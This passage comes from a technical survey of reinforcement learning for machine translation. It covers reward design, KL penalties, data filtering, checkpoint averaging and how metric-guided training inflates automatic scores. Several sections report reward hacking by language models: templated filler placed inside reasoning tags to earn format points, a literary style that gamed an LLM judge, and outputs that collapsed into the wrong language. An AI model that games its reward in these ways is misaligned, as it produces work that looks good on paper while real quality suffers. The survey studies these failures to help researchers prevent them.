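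The content of the reasoning may explain this. In mathematics, models try an approach, check it and go back if it fails. Rajaee and colleagues found that when models translate, they mostly go through the text segment by segment, without comparing alternatives or revising. Zebaze and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a stronger model's explanations of how to translate, and it did no better than a model fine-tuned on translations alone. Fine-tuning on the stronger model's draft translations and revisions gained up to 3.5 BLEU points. But using the stronger model to improve or extend the training translations helped more, and didn't make the finished model slower.

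Tencent also found that reasoning brought limited improvements in its first experiments for Hunyuan-MT, according to *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*. It built the Chimera model to merge several complete translations instead.

### Stock phrases between the tags

A format reward can check whether there is text between the reasoning tags, but not whether that text is useful. Feng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Tower models often filled the space with minimal or templated placeholder text, which they call format hacking. Qwen2.5 usually wrote real analyses, though it sometimes fell back on a single sentence. Its reasoning also shifted from English to the target language, although the reward didn't require this.

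Ye and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 on texts from several fields, and it did worse. For Chinese to English, three stock sentences containing nothing about the particular sentence being translated made up about 73 per cent of all the reasoning. The shortest was "I will translate this Chinese sentence into English." The other two added that the model would identify the key phrases.

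Translation scores kept rising while the reasoning collapsed into stock phrases, so the collapse apparently did the translations little harm. The stock phrases earned the format point as reliably as a careful analysis would, and the metric scored only the translation. If reasoning doesn't improve the translation, this reward gives the model no incentive to reason carefully.

*Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) uses a more detailed format reward that penalizes empty tags, tags in the wrong order and text after the final tag, and gives points for numbered steps. These rules prevent some shortcuts, but a model could still number stock phrases. The total reward therefore includes a separate score for the reasoning itself, with a weight of 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the format and 0.75 for the translation.

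### When a broken format pays more

A badly designed reward can encourage a model to break the format. *R1-T1* gives 1 point for a correct format and 0 for an incorrect one, and uses COMET to score the translation. The paper warns that the model may produce an incorrect format to avoid a low COMET score.

Some versions of COMET give negative scores. Suppose the COMET score is added to a format reward of 1, and an output in the wrong format gets 0 in total because the program can't extract a translation. A translation that scores −1.2 would then earn −0.2 in the correct format but 0 with a missing tag. Training would make missing tags more probable for the sentences the model translates worst. *R1-T1* doesn't report how often this happened.

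It fixes this by raising negative COMET scores to 0, so that every output in the correct format earns at least 1. This removes the incentive, but it also gives all translations with negative scores the same reward, so the model can't learn which of them is least bad. MT-R1-Zero's fixed reward of −3 avoids this problem because it is already below any likely translation score, so the scores don't need to be changed.

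### Long reasoning and long translations

The invented rules for drinking whisky were part of the translation, so the metric scored them and they raised the reward directly. The metric never scores padding in the reasoning, which takes extra time and money but need never be shown to the reader. A length test like the one in RAFT+ should therefore count only the words of the translation. Otherwise it would reject good translations because the reasoning before them was long.

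Repetition penalties can likewise apply to either part. Tencent penalises repetition in the output of a model that translates directly. Ye and colleagues penalise it in the reasoning, by subtracting a weighted version of

1 − (number of different 20-token sequences) / (number of all 20-token sequences).

If a piece of reasoning contains 200 such sequences and 150 of them are distinct, the penalty is 0.25 before weighting. This discourages a model from repeating itself within a single output, but not from using the same stock phrase once in every output.

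### Starting from examples

Ye and colleagues argue that a model needs training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1 produce about 7,000 translations with reasoning. GPT-4o then rated each sentence's difficulty and rewrote the reasoning to be short for easy sentences and detailed for hard ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on these examples before training it with GRPO, and called the method Translation with Thought (TwT).

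They tested it on the kinds of text used in training and on new kinds, such as conversation and social media. Quality here is the average of BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi, and the token counts cover only the reasoning.

| Training | Quality, familiar texts | Tokens | Quality, new texts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.99 | – | 64.71 | – |
| GRPO without examples | 64.18 | 62 | 65.29 | 59 |
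| Examples not matched to difficulty, then GRPO | 64.68 | 748 | 66.17 | 720 |
| Examples matched to difficulty, then GRPO | 64.52 | 301 | 66.12 | 271 |
| The same, with the repetition penalty (TwT) | 64.77 | 278 | 66.28 | 263 |

On familiar texts, GRPO without examples achieved about 80 per cent of TwT's gain with less than a quarter of the reasoning. On new texts it achieved only 37 per cent, so the examples mattered more there. Matching the examples to difficulty cut the reasoning by about 60 per cent but didn't improve the translations.

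These results don't prove that the reasoning caused the extra gain. The examples also contained 7,000 translations from stronger models, and Ye and colleagues didn't train a model on those translations alone before applying GRPO. They also looked at 150 of TwT's worst translations and found cases where the model settled on the right wording in its reasoning but used different wording in the translation.

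TwT outscored two larger models on automatic metrics but did worse when professional translators judged the translations. Averaged over eight familiar fields, the 14-billion-parameter TwT scored 66.62 with 291 tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 65.40 with 586 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.23 without reasoning. Across 100 pairs of translations, the translators preferred DeepSeek-R1's in 47 per cent of cases and TwT's in 41 per cent. Against DeepSeek-V3, TwT lost by 40.5 to 27.5 per cent. TwT's reward included both BLEU and COMET, which probably inflated its average.

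Fine-tuning on examples of reasoning can also lower translation quality if no reinforcement learning follows. *R1-T1* used 2,000 sentence pairs with reasoning based on six strategies of human translators, such as translating a draft back into the original language to check it. Fine-tuning on these gave an average COMET score of 0.525 on the languages used in training, compared with 0.623 for fine-tuning on the translations alone. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.626, barely above fine-tuning on the translations alone, even though COMET was the reward.

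The best evidence for reasoning comes from Swiss legal texts. In *The Price of Reasoning*, Jungo and An (2026) used GRPO with a chrF reward to train Qwen3.5 models, which could already reason. They switched reasoning on or off separately during training and testing. The costs are their estimates for translating about 18,100 test sentences.

| Reasoning in training | Reasoning in testing | COMET, 4B model | COMET, 9B model | Output tokens, 9B model | Cost, 9B model |
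|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 79.09 | 81.66 | 1.05 million | $0.09 |
| no | yes | 81.05 | 82.32 | 20.67 million | $1.03 |
| yes | no | 78.61 | 80.80 | 2.00 million | $0.19 |
| yes | yes | 82.05 | 82.50 | 6.27 million | $0.28 |

Reasoning during both training and testing raised COMET by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one. COMET was not the reward, so these gains are more credible than those of R1-T1. For the larger model, most of the gain came from reasoning during testing. Training with reasoning mainly shortened it, although the reward did not penalize length.

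Reasoning may still be poor value. The larger model without reasoning scored within 0.4 points of the smaller model with reasoning, and cost $0.09 to run, compared with $0.24. The results may also be specific to legal text, where a wrong term matters a great deal, or to models that could reason from the start.

### A judge for literary translation

Wang, Meng and Zhou (2026), in *DeepTrans*, rewarded the reasoning directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to translate English literary sentences, many with metaphors or similes, into Chinese. Learned metrics agree poorly with human judgement on such texts, so they used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. It scored each translation from 0 to 100 and the reasoning 0, 1 or 2, depending on how thoroughly it analysed the sentence. The reward was

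r = translation score + 20 × reasoning score,

or 0 if the format was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 also checked the format, because early models had put explanations inside the translation. A program that only looks for tags can't detect this.

Detailed reasoning adds 40 points to the reward, so a translation scored 50 with detailed reasoning gets a higher reward than one scored 80 with none. That is a strong incentive, but weaker ones failed. Without the reasoning score, the model soon stopped reasoning. When the researchers required at least 10 tokens of reasoning, it wrote empty phrases about needing to understand the sentence first. Both versions also translated worse than the full method. A penalty for reasoning longer than 400 tokens didn't help and slowed the improvement.

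The model also gamed the translation score. Halfway through training, it was writing in the style of classical Chinese literature, which the judge scored highly but which doesn't suit most modern books, and its COMETKiwi score fell. By the end of training, the model had dropped this style and its COMETKiwi score had recovered. When the judge used a 3-point scale instead, the style became stronger. Wang and colleagues think that a coarse scale hides small improvements, so the model gets no signal to move away from a style that already scores well.

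Five human evaluators compared DeepTrans with three other models, choosing the best and worst translation of each sentence. On the main test set, DeepTrans's share of "best" votes for literary quality exceeded its share of "worst" votes by 26.5 percentage points. The figure was 10.9 points for DRT-14B, a larger reasoning model trained on example translations, and −26.9 for DeepTrans before reinforcement learning. DeepTrans also led on accuracy and fluency, so its gains weren't limited to higher scores from the LLM judge.

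## What do data thresholds, KL penalties and checkpoint averaging contribute?

Language gates, alignment scores and combined rewards all change the reward for an output. Researchers can also leave the reward unchanged and instead choose the training sentences more carefully, constrain the policy during training, or combine its weights with the original model's afterwards.

### Removing bad sentence pairs

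Large collections of parallel text contain many pairs in which one sentence is a poor translation of the other. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2024), Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues used COMET-QE to remove such pairs because they expected cleaner data to make reinforcement learning more stable. They scored 4.5 million English–German pairs and over 40 million English–French pairs, then fine-tuned T5-Large, an older text-generation model, on top-scoring subsets of different sizes. The best size was 500,000 pairs for German and 300,000 for French.

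Next they trained the fine-tuned models with PPO. The table shows the English-to-German results with COMET-QE as the reward.

| Data for fine-tuning | Data for PPO | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | no PPO | 35.04 | 84.4 | 74.7 |
| filtered | no PPO | 35.45 | 85.5 | 75.9 |
| all | all | 34.21 | 85.6 | 74.8 |
| all | filtered | 35.48 | 85.7 | 74.5 |
| filtered | filtered | 35.96 | 86.7 | 75.9 |

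The model that used filtered data throughout did best, but mostly because it was already better before PPO. PPO added 1.2 or 1.3 COMET points whichever data it used and barely changed BLEURT.

Filtering the PPO data may have improved PPO's effect on BLEU, which fell by 0.8 points with the full data and rose by 0.4 when only the PPO data was filtered. COMET-QE doesn't use reference translations, so any real benefit at this stage must have come from better source sentences. The difference may also be due to chance, since a model that used a random subset for both stages also gained 0.45 BLEU points from PPO.

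The French results support the same conclusion. Filtering raised BLEU from 31.5 to 35.6 after fine-tuning, but after PPO the filtered model led by only 0.75 BLEU points and 0.2 COMET points. These are final scores, so they provide little evidence about whether filtering made training steadier.

The choice of filter mattered a lot. When Ramos and colleagues selected French pairs by the similarity of their XLM-R vectors instead, BLEU after fine-tuning dropped to 25.0, well below the score with no filter. They left two smaller datasets of about 215,000 and 242,000 pairs unfiltered because they feared having too little data left.

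### Choosing sentences the model can learn from

Filters for GRPO have a different purpose, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when all rewards in a group are equal, only the KL term affects the model. When they are nearly equal, GRPO mostly magnifies noise.

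Liu and colleagues selected whole language directions, keeping only those where the starting model scored between 1 and 20 spBLEU. To test this rule, they also trained a model with WALAR on all the directions. Selection added 0.4 spBLEU points and 0.2 xCOMET points for translation from the seven test languages, and 0.1 spBLEU points and 0.8 xCOMET points for translation into them. These gains are small, and measuring spBLEU requires some reference translations in every language, even though the training itself doesn't.

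They also removed unusually short or long sentences and, in four languages, sentences where names made up more than 60 per cent of the tokens.

Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, selected individual sentences. They work at the Chinese company Xiaomi, and their model, MiLMMT-46, translates between 46 languages. They began with 263,982 source sentences from the model's supervised training data and discarded the reference translations. For each sentence they sampled eight translations and calculated the rewards, which run from 0 to 1. They kept a sentence only if

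0.30 < mean reward < 0.95 and standard deviation ≥ 0.05.

This left 31,572 sentences, or 12 per cent. They used 1,000 of these for validation and the rest for training.

The upper limit on the mean removes sentences that the model already translates almost perfectly, according to the metrics, and the lower limit removes sentences for which nearly all candidates fail. Wrong-language outputs get a reward of 0, so if a correct translation scores about 0.85, at least three of the eight candidates must be in the right language for the sentence to stay.

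After filtering, the training set has 2,205 sentences for English to Russian and 1,776 for English to Czech, but only two for Italian to English and one for Spanish to English. The model probably translates these last two pairs so consistently that few groups passed the test, although the original mix of languages also plays a part.

Filtering requires scoring eight translations of every sentence, or about 2.1 million translations before training begins, compared with about 730,000 for three passes through the training set. Han and colleagues report no run on the unfiltered data, so the benefit of these thresholds is unknown.

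Garcia-Estrada and colleagues varied the number of training sentences. GRPO brought no significant improvement for Basque or Traditional Chinese with 100 or 250 English sentences, but it did with 500. The gains were larger with 1,000, where chrF++ rose from 47.6 to 49.0 for Basque and from 14.1 to 16.8 for Traditional Chinese. Supervised fine-tuning on the same number of sentence pairs had a similar threshold. Smaller sets may also have meant fewer training steps, so 500 may not be the minimum for other setups.

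### Why these filters don't block reward hacking

All these filters select source sentences, but reward hacking happens in the outputs, most of which don't exist yet when the filters run. Even with a good source sentence, a Korean translation can score higher than the Chinese one the user requested.

In WALAR's ablation, the run with MetricX-24 as the only reward still collapsed, even though it used the same selected language directions as the full method.

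A threshold on the standard deviation of candidate scores could favour sentences prone to reward hacking. Suppose seven candidates are sound translations that score 0.80, and the eighth adds an invented clause and scores 0.96. The standard deviation is 0.053, so the sentence stays in the training set, where it can only train the model to add the clause. Without the eighth candidate, the standard deviation would be 0 and the filter would discard the sentence.

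Unlike a filter on sources, the tests in RAFT+ reject outputs during training. Filtering sources can make learning more efficient, but it also needs tests that reject bad outputs.

### What a KL penalty measures

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the policy π and the frozen reference model π_ref, it is

KL = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

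The sum runs over every possible output y, too many to calculate, so GRPO estimates the divergence from the tokens it has sampled. The obvious estimate for one token is −log q, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This estimate is correct on average, but it varies a lot and is often negative, although the true divergence never is.

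GRPO estimates the KL divergence with q − log q − 1, where q = π_ref/π, instead of −log q. Under the policy, the average of q is Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so adding q − 1 leaves the average estimate unchanged. The new estimate is never negative and usually varies less.

For example, suppose only two words are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the true divergence is 0.19. The obvious estimate is 0.47 for the first word and −0.92 for the second, while GRPO's is 0.10 for the first and 0.58 for the second. Both estimates average 0.19 when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

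The formula also shows how hard the penalty pulls. Differentiating GRPO's objective with respect to a sampled token's log-probability gives, at the first update after sampling,

A − β(1 − q),

leaving out factors that scale both terms equally. A is the output's advantage and β the weight of the penalty. If the token has become more probable since training began, q lies between 0 and 1, so the pull back towards the reference model is always smaller than β. With a β of 0.01, the pull can't reach 0.01 however far the token has moved. The lone overrated output in a group of eight can have an advantage of 2.65, which is at least 265 times as strong.

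The penalty is much stronger for tokens that have become very improbable, because q then grows without limit. But the policy rarely samples such tokens, so the stronger penalty seldom applies.

### Did the weight of the penalty matter?

WALAR's experiments give the clearest evidence that a weak KL penalty is not enough to prevent collapse. Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.01 in every run, including the one with MetricX-24 alone, where LLaMAX's wrong-language output rose from 8 to 92 per cent. They didn't try a larger β, which might have slowed or prevented the collapse.

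Feng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with COMETKiwi as the reward, three times with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.01 and three times with no penalty. The penalty kept the model's responses short. Without it, response length fell at first and then rose unevenly, mostly because the reasoning grew. COMETKiwi scores for English to Chinese were similar either way. Feng and colleagues dropped the penalty because it discouraged the model from exploring responses of different lengths.

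COMETKiwi was also the reward in these runs, so the comparison shows that the penalty did little to limit the reward, but not whether it affected translation quality. BLEU would have been more informative, since it fell by eight points for this model and language pair when COMETKiwi was the reward and β was 0.

The most direct test of KL strength in translation comes from Garcia-Estrada and colleagues. They trained the 600-million-parameter NLLB with weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 and compared the best chrF++ score from each run. For Basque the four scores ranged from 51.03 to 51.23. For Traditional Chinese they ranged from 18.59 to 19.20, and the highest came from the run without a penalty. (The paper's formula for the penalty has the ratio the other way up, which makes it stricter on tokens that have become more probable.)

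Their explanation is that training only a small set of added weights already restrains the model. This restraint did protect the model's other languages. Across 39 checks on French, Hindi and Russian, which weren't part of the training, chrF++ changed by between −0.16 and +1.13 points. But it did not reliably prevent collapse, because the 10,000-step run in which Tibetan translation collapsed used the same small set of weights and a β of 0.001.

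Comparing the best score from each run hides the collapse that a KL penalty is supposed to prevent. A run that collapsed after its best checkpoint would look as good as a stable run with the same best score. Comparing final scores would be a better test.

*OneQuery* (2026) describes a system for understanding search queries in online shops, with query translation as one of several tasks. It reports that a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) consistently lowered performance, apparently because the policy stayed too close to its supervised starting point.

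None of these experiments tested several KL penalties on a reward already known to cause a collapse, such as MetricX-24 without a gate. We would need that experiment to learn whether a KL penalty can control reward hacking in translation, and how much it would reduce the legitimate gains.

Attia and Fikri set the KL coefficient β to 0.04 but updated the reference model every 16 steps instead of keeping it frozen. A penalty of this kind limits how quickly the policy changes, but over a long run the policy can still move far from where it started.

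Their reward is the chrF++ similarity between an English sentence and the result of NLLB translating it into another language and back. A model could easily exploit this by leaving the English unchanged both times, which would earn a perfect score. NLLB evidently didn't do this on a large scale, because chrF++ against human references rose in all six languages they tested. The KL penalty may have helped prevent it, but they didn't isolate the penalty's effect, and the special token that specifies NLLB's output language may also have helped.

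### Averaging the old and new models

Checkpoint interpolation acts after training has finished. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Han and colleagues saved one before reinforcement learning and one after, and combined them weight by weight:

θ_α = α θ_SFT + (1 − α) θ_RL.

Here θ_SFT stands for the weights after supervised fine-tuning, θ_RL for the weights after reinforcement learning, and α for the supervised model's share of the average. With an α of 0.5, each new weight is halfway between the two old ones. Averaging makes sense only because one model was trained from the other, and averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

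Han and colleagues used a fairly standard reinforcement learning setup, running GRPO with eight samples per sentence and a β of 0.001 on models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The reward was the average of the reference-free, 10-billion-parameter versions of xCOMET and COMETKiwi, or 0 if a language detector found the wrong language.

Reinforcement learning raised the learned metrics but reduced overlap with the references. Averaging checkpoints reversed most of that reduction. Compared with the models immediately after reinforcement learning, averaging raised spBLEU by 2.79, 3.70 and 4.21 points at the three sizes, while lowering reference-based xCOMET by only 0.53, 0.56 and 0.54.

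If both scores changed in a straight line from one checkpoint to the other, the midpoint would recover half of the lost spBLEU and keep half of the xCOMET gain. Across the three sizes, the averaged models recovered about 75 per cent of the spBLEU loss and kept about 68 per cent of the xCOMET gain. They ended 1.21 spBLEU points below the supervised models and 1.17 xCOMET points above them.

Moving further towards the supervised model was less worthwhile, as the scores of the 12-billion-parameter model show:

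| Change in α | Change in spBLEU | Change in xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | +4.21 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | +1.31 | −0.55 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | +0.37 | −0.39 |

Averaging takes much less compute to adjust than a KL penalty, because trying another α requires only an evaluation, while trying another β requires a new training run. The two may also work together, but the penalty used here was evidently too weak to keep the policy's wording close to the references, since spBLEU fell by nearly five points during training.

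Averaging weakens real improvements along with bad habits. Han and colleagues consider the remaining spBLEU loss less important than the gains on learned metrics, but that judgement depends on what a drop in spBLEU means. They also applied averaging to models that a language gate had already protected, so it is unknown whether averaging would restore a model that had collapsed as LLaMAX did.

The finished 12-billion-parameter model has the highest reference-free xCOMET and COMETKiwi scores in the full 46-language comparison, ahead of Google Translate, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but those two metrics were also its training reward. On spBLEU, which was not part of the reward, it averages 35.14, just above GPT-5's 34.94 and below Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro. The smallest model's results are more convincing, because it beats TranslateGemma-4B on every reported metric, including spBLEU, with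 a quarter of the parameters.

### A larger model as the restraint

Han and colleagues also tried to pass on the 12-billion-parameter model's gains by on-policy distillation. The smaller model, called the student, writes a translation, and the larger one, the teacher, calculates how probable it finds each token. The token's reward is

log π_teacher − log π_student,

so the student learns to avoid tokens that it finds more probable than the teacher does. No translation metric is involved at this stage, although the teacher learned from one.

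They also combined distillation with the usual metric reward, weighting the distillation loss by λ. The table compares both approaches with reinforcement learning followed by averaging. The xCOMET scores use references.

| Student and training | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, reinforcement learning and averaging | 30.51 | 85.94 |
| 1B, distillation only | 30.47 | 85.22 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning and averaging | 33.96 | 90.91 |
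| 4B, distillation only | 34.17 | 90.82 |
| 4B, metric reward and distillation, λ = 1 | 33.98 | 90.98 |
| 4B, metric reward and distillation, λ = 0.001 | 30.20 | 91.47 |

Distillation roughly matched averaging for the larger student and fell slightly short for the smaller one. Han and colleagues conclude that distillation is another way to reach the same balance between the two scores but does not improve that balance.

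The last two rows are also relevant to KL penalties because the distillation loss, averaged over the student's samples, is the KL divergence between student and teacher. λ therefore works like a β with the teacher as the reference model. Raising λ from 0.001 to 1 preserved almost four spBLEU points and lowered xCOMET by half a point. A KL term can therefore limit changes in a translator's wording if its weight is large enough.

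The teacher was a larger model that had already been through reinforcement learning and checkpoint averaging, so moving towards it could itself improve the student. A KL penalty with a weight of 1 might not work as well with the original supervised model as the reference, because it would mostly hold the policy back.

### Stopping before the damage

The simplest safeguard is to save checkpoints throughout training and keep the best one. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues evaluated their models on 100 sentences every 50 steps. Even in the Tibetan run that collapsed, the smaller model's best checkpoint was 2.47 chrF++ points above the original NLLB. The Spanish-to-Yoruba run finished 3.43 points below its starting score, but its best checkpoint was 0.11 points above it.

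The metric used to select a checkpoint should not be part of the reward. During reinforcement learning for MiLMMT-46, Han and colleagues measured the reward on their validation sentences every 50 steps. It rose early and then levelled off at all three model sizes. The gains in reward therefore extended to sentences outside the training set, but a policy that exploits the metric would exploit it on those sentences too. A lexical metric can reveal some of this exploitation, but it requires a few reference translations for each language.

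Early stopping also helps only if reinforcement learning produces a checkpoint better than the initial model. In one of He and colleagues' RAFT runs, BLEURT fell from the start, so the best available model was that initial model.

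## How can one tell whether the translations improved?

If a metric has helped to produce a translation, its score for that translation is weak evidence of quality. Pombal and colleagues call the resulting distortion metric interference. Normally, a metric M scores a model's translation h(x) of a source x, with a reference translation r if there is one:

q = M(x, h(x), r).

Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′:

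q = M(x, h(x; M′), r).

M′ may be the same metric as M or a different one that makes similar mistakes. The interference is direct when M′ is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect when M′ has influenced the model's weights, for example by being used to select the training data. Reinforcement learning against a metric causes indirect interference, because the finished model translates without using the metric.

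### Selecting data and selecting outputs

Pombal and colleagues measured one case of each kind. For the indirect case, they trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small LLM from Google, each on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One copy got a random sample, and each of the others got the pairs that a particular QE metric scored highest. The table shows English-to-Chinese results on WMT 2023 data. Lower MetricX scores are better.

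| Training pairs chosen by | chrF | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance | 24.36 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| COMETKiwi | 26.57 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

On each metric, the model trained on the data that metric selected scores best. All three filters beat random selection on all three learned metrics, so filtering probably helped, but these scores don't show which filter is best.

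For the direct case, the researchers sampled 20 translations of each sentence from the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2. They then used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which scores every candidate against the others and keeps the one with the highest average. These are again English-to-Chinese results:

| Output chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy search | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 |
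| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point but lowered chrF by 3.5. COMETKiwi and xCOMET each rose by about 0.7, so a researcher who checked the result with either one would have taken it as confirmation. BLEURT fell slightly, but only for this language pair. The learned metrics all agreed in the other three directions tested.

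### Why a second learned metric is a weak check

Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter Tower with the 70-billion-parameter version to see what a gain without interference looks like. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70 per cent of sentences. When the researchers instead used COMET to choose the outputs, the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63 per cent, and COMET rose while chrF fell for roughly a third. Even sentences whose chrF score stayed the same tended to gain on COMET.

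Choosing translations by BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly, though less strongly. The two metrics' scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75, partly because both were trained on similar human ratings. So if training inflates one learned metric, it probably inflates the others too, and their agreement is weak evidence of quality.

The inflation also appears when metric scores are compared with human ratings. At WMT 2024, a Tower system that chose its outputs by COMET came first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in the human ranking.

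Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates the COMET score a translation would have received without interference. It trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on translations from systems that did not use COMET, to predict their COMET scores from chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. It then replaces the affected system's COMET scores with predictions. Suppose translations with a certain combination of scores on the other four metrics usually have a COMET score of 0.86. If the affected system's translation has the same combination but a COMET score of 0.89, MintAdjust lowers the score to about 0.86.

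The researchers compared the Tower system with its competitors in 11 language pairs and measured how well each metric reproduced the human ranking. Their measure also accounts for how certain each difference between systems is, based on both the metric's scores and the raters' scores. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Metric | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
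| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

COMET ranked the system at least as accurately as xCOMET and MetricX, even though the system used COMET to choose its outputs, so switching to another learned metric would not have helped. This version of MintAdjust barely improved on COMET. Another version, which learned from all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics, reached 0.866 on all competitors, but it was the best of many variants, so some of that gain may be luck. MintAdjust's inputs are also somewhat inflated, which limits how much it can correct.

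Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or preference optimisation. They expect indirect interference to do less harm than direct interference, and their filtering results fit that. But online training may distort scores more than filtering does, because it repeats the selection on thousands of new samples, while a filter acts once on existing translations.

### A lead on the reward's own metrics

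Han and colleagues measured the 12-billion-parameter MiLMMT-46's lead over Google Translate, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 with reference-free xCOMET and COMETKiwi. These two metrics also formed the model's reward, so the comparison is a clear case of interference.

MiLMMT's lead is less complete when xCOMET also receives a reference translation, with the model coming first or second in three of the four groups of language directions. This is still not an independent check, because the underlying metric is the same.

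Interference from reinforcement learning can't explain the whole lead, though. For translation out of English, the supervised model already scored 93.46 on reference-based xCOMET, compared with 93.06 for GPT-5 and 91.39 for Google Translate. Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.17, so the model overtook it only after training on the metric. Han and colleagues report only automatic scores, so without human ratings their claim to have passed Gemini 3 Pro is unproven.

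### What human raters made of the 2025 competition

Unlike the MiLMMT comparison, WMT's 2025 competition had both automatic and human scores for the same systems, several of which had used metrics in training or in choosing outputs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined five automatic scores, two from LLM judges and one each from MetricX-24, xCOMET and COMETKiwi, into one called AutoRank. For each metric, it subtracted the median system's score and divided by the gap between the best score and the 25th percentile. It then averaged the results and rescaled them to run from 1, the best, to the number of systems, so a system's AutoRank can be a fraction such as 4.2 and may differ from its place in the order.

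Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had an AutoRank of 1.0 in every language pair but one. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported this as an outright win, with Tencent taking first place in 30 of 31 pairs.

The human ratings came later, for 16 of the pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, finishing in the top group in 14 of the 16. Shy-hunyuan-MT got the highest human score of any machine system only for English to Korean, where its lead over Gemini was not statistically significant. It ranked among the top few in many other pairs, but between eighth and twelfth for English to Japanese.

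The organisers suggest that the system's training explains this. Tencent had used GRPO, with a larger version of xCOMET and an LLM judge as rewards. The judge used GEMBA, the same method as AutoRank's two judges, but with a different LLM. Three of AutoRank's five scores were therefore closely related to the rewards.

This is the best available evidence that metric interference also affects reinforcement learning, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The system's paper, *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), also mentions distillation and an ensemble. The training was still of some use. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system within the competition's limits on size and openness in 10 of the 16 pairs, and it finished second overall for English to Czech, ahead of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.

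For two other entries, the organisers also tested the starting models, which allows a closer comparison. One of them, CommandA-WMT, adds preference training, reasoning and MBR decoding to Command A, a 111-billion-parameter LLM from Cohere. Human scores run from 0 to 100.

| Direction | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
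| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all six directions. The human score improved in four, fell slightly for German and dropped by more than half for Egyptian Arabic. The size of the AutoRank gain did not predict these declines, since it was larger for Egyptian Arabic than for either Ukrainian direction.

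The other entry, Laniqo, builds on the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM and also uses MBR decoding and quality estimation. For English to Italian, its metric-based AutoRank was much better than EuroLLM's (7.6 against 15.2, where lower is better), but human raters scored it slightly lower (53.4 against 56.6).

The automatic metrics failed worst on Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on AutoRank but got 3.2 out of 100 from human raters, while GPT-4.1 got 77.0. Across the 18 machine systems that people rated, the rank correlation between automatic and human results was about −0.3, so systems that ranked higher on the metrics tended to rank lower with people.

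Metric-guided training doesn't always inflate a system's rank. Alibaba's Algharb system had the fourth-best AutoRank for English to Chinese, but human raters put it first. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025*, describe training it by preference alignment and choosing its outputs by combining MBR decoding with word alignment. The word alignment may have limited the inflation, as it did in WALAR, but no ablation confirms this. Algharb failed on Egyptian Arabic, however, where it scored 3.2.

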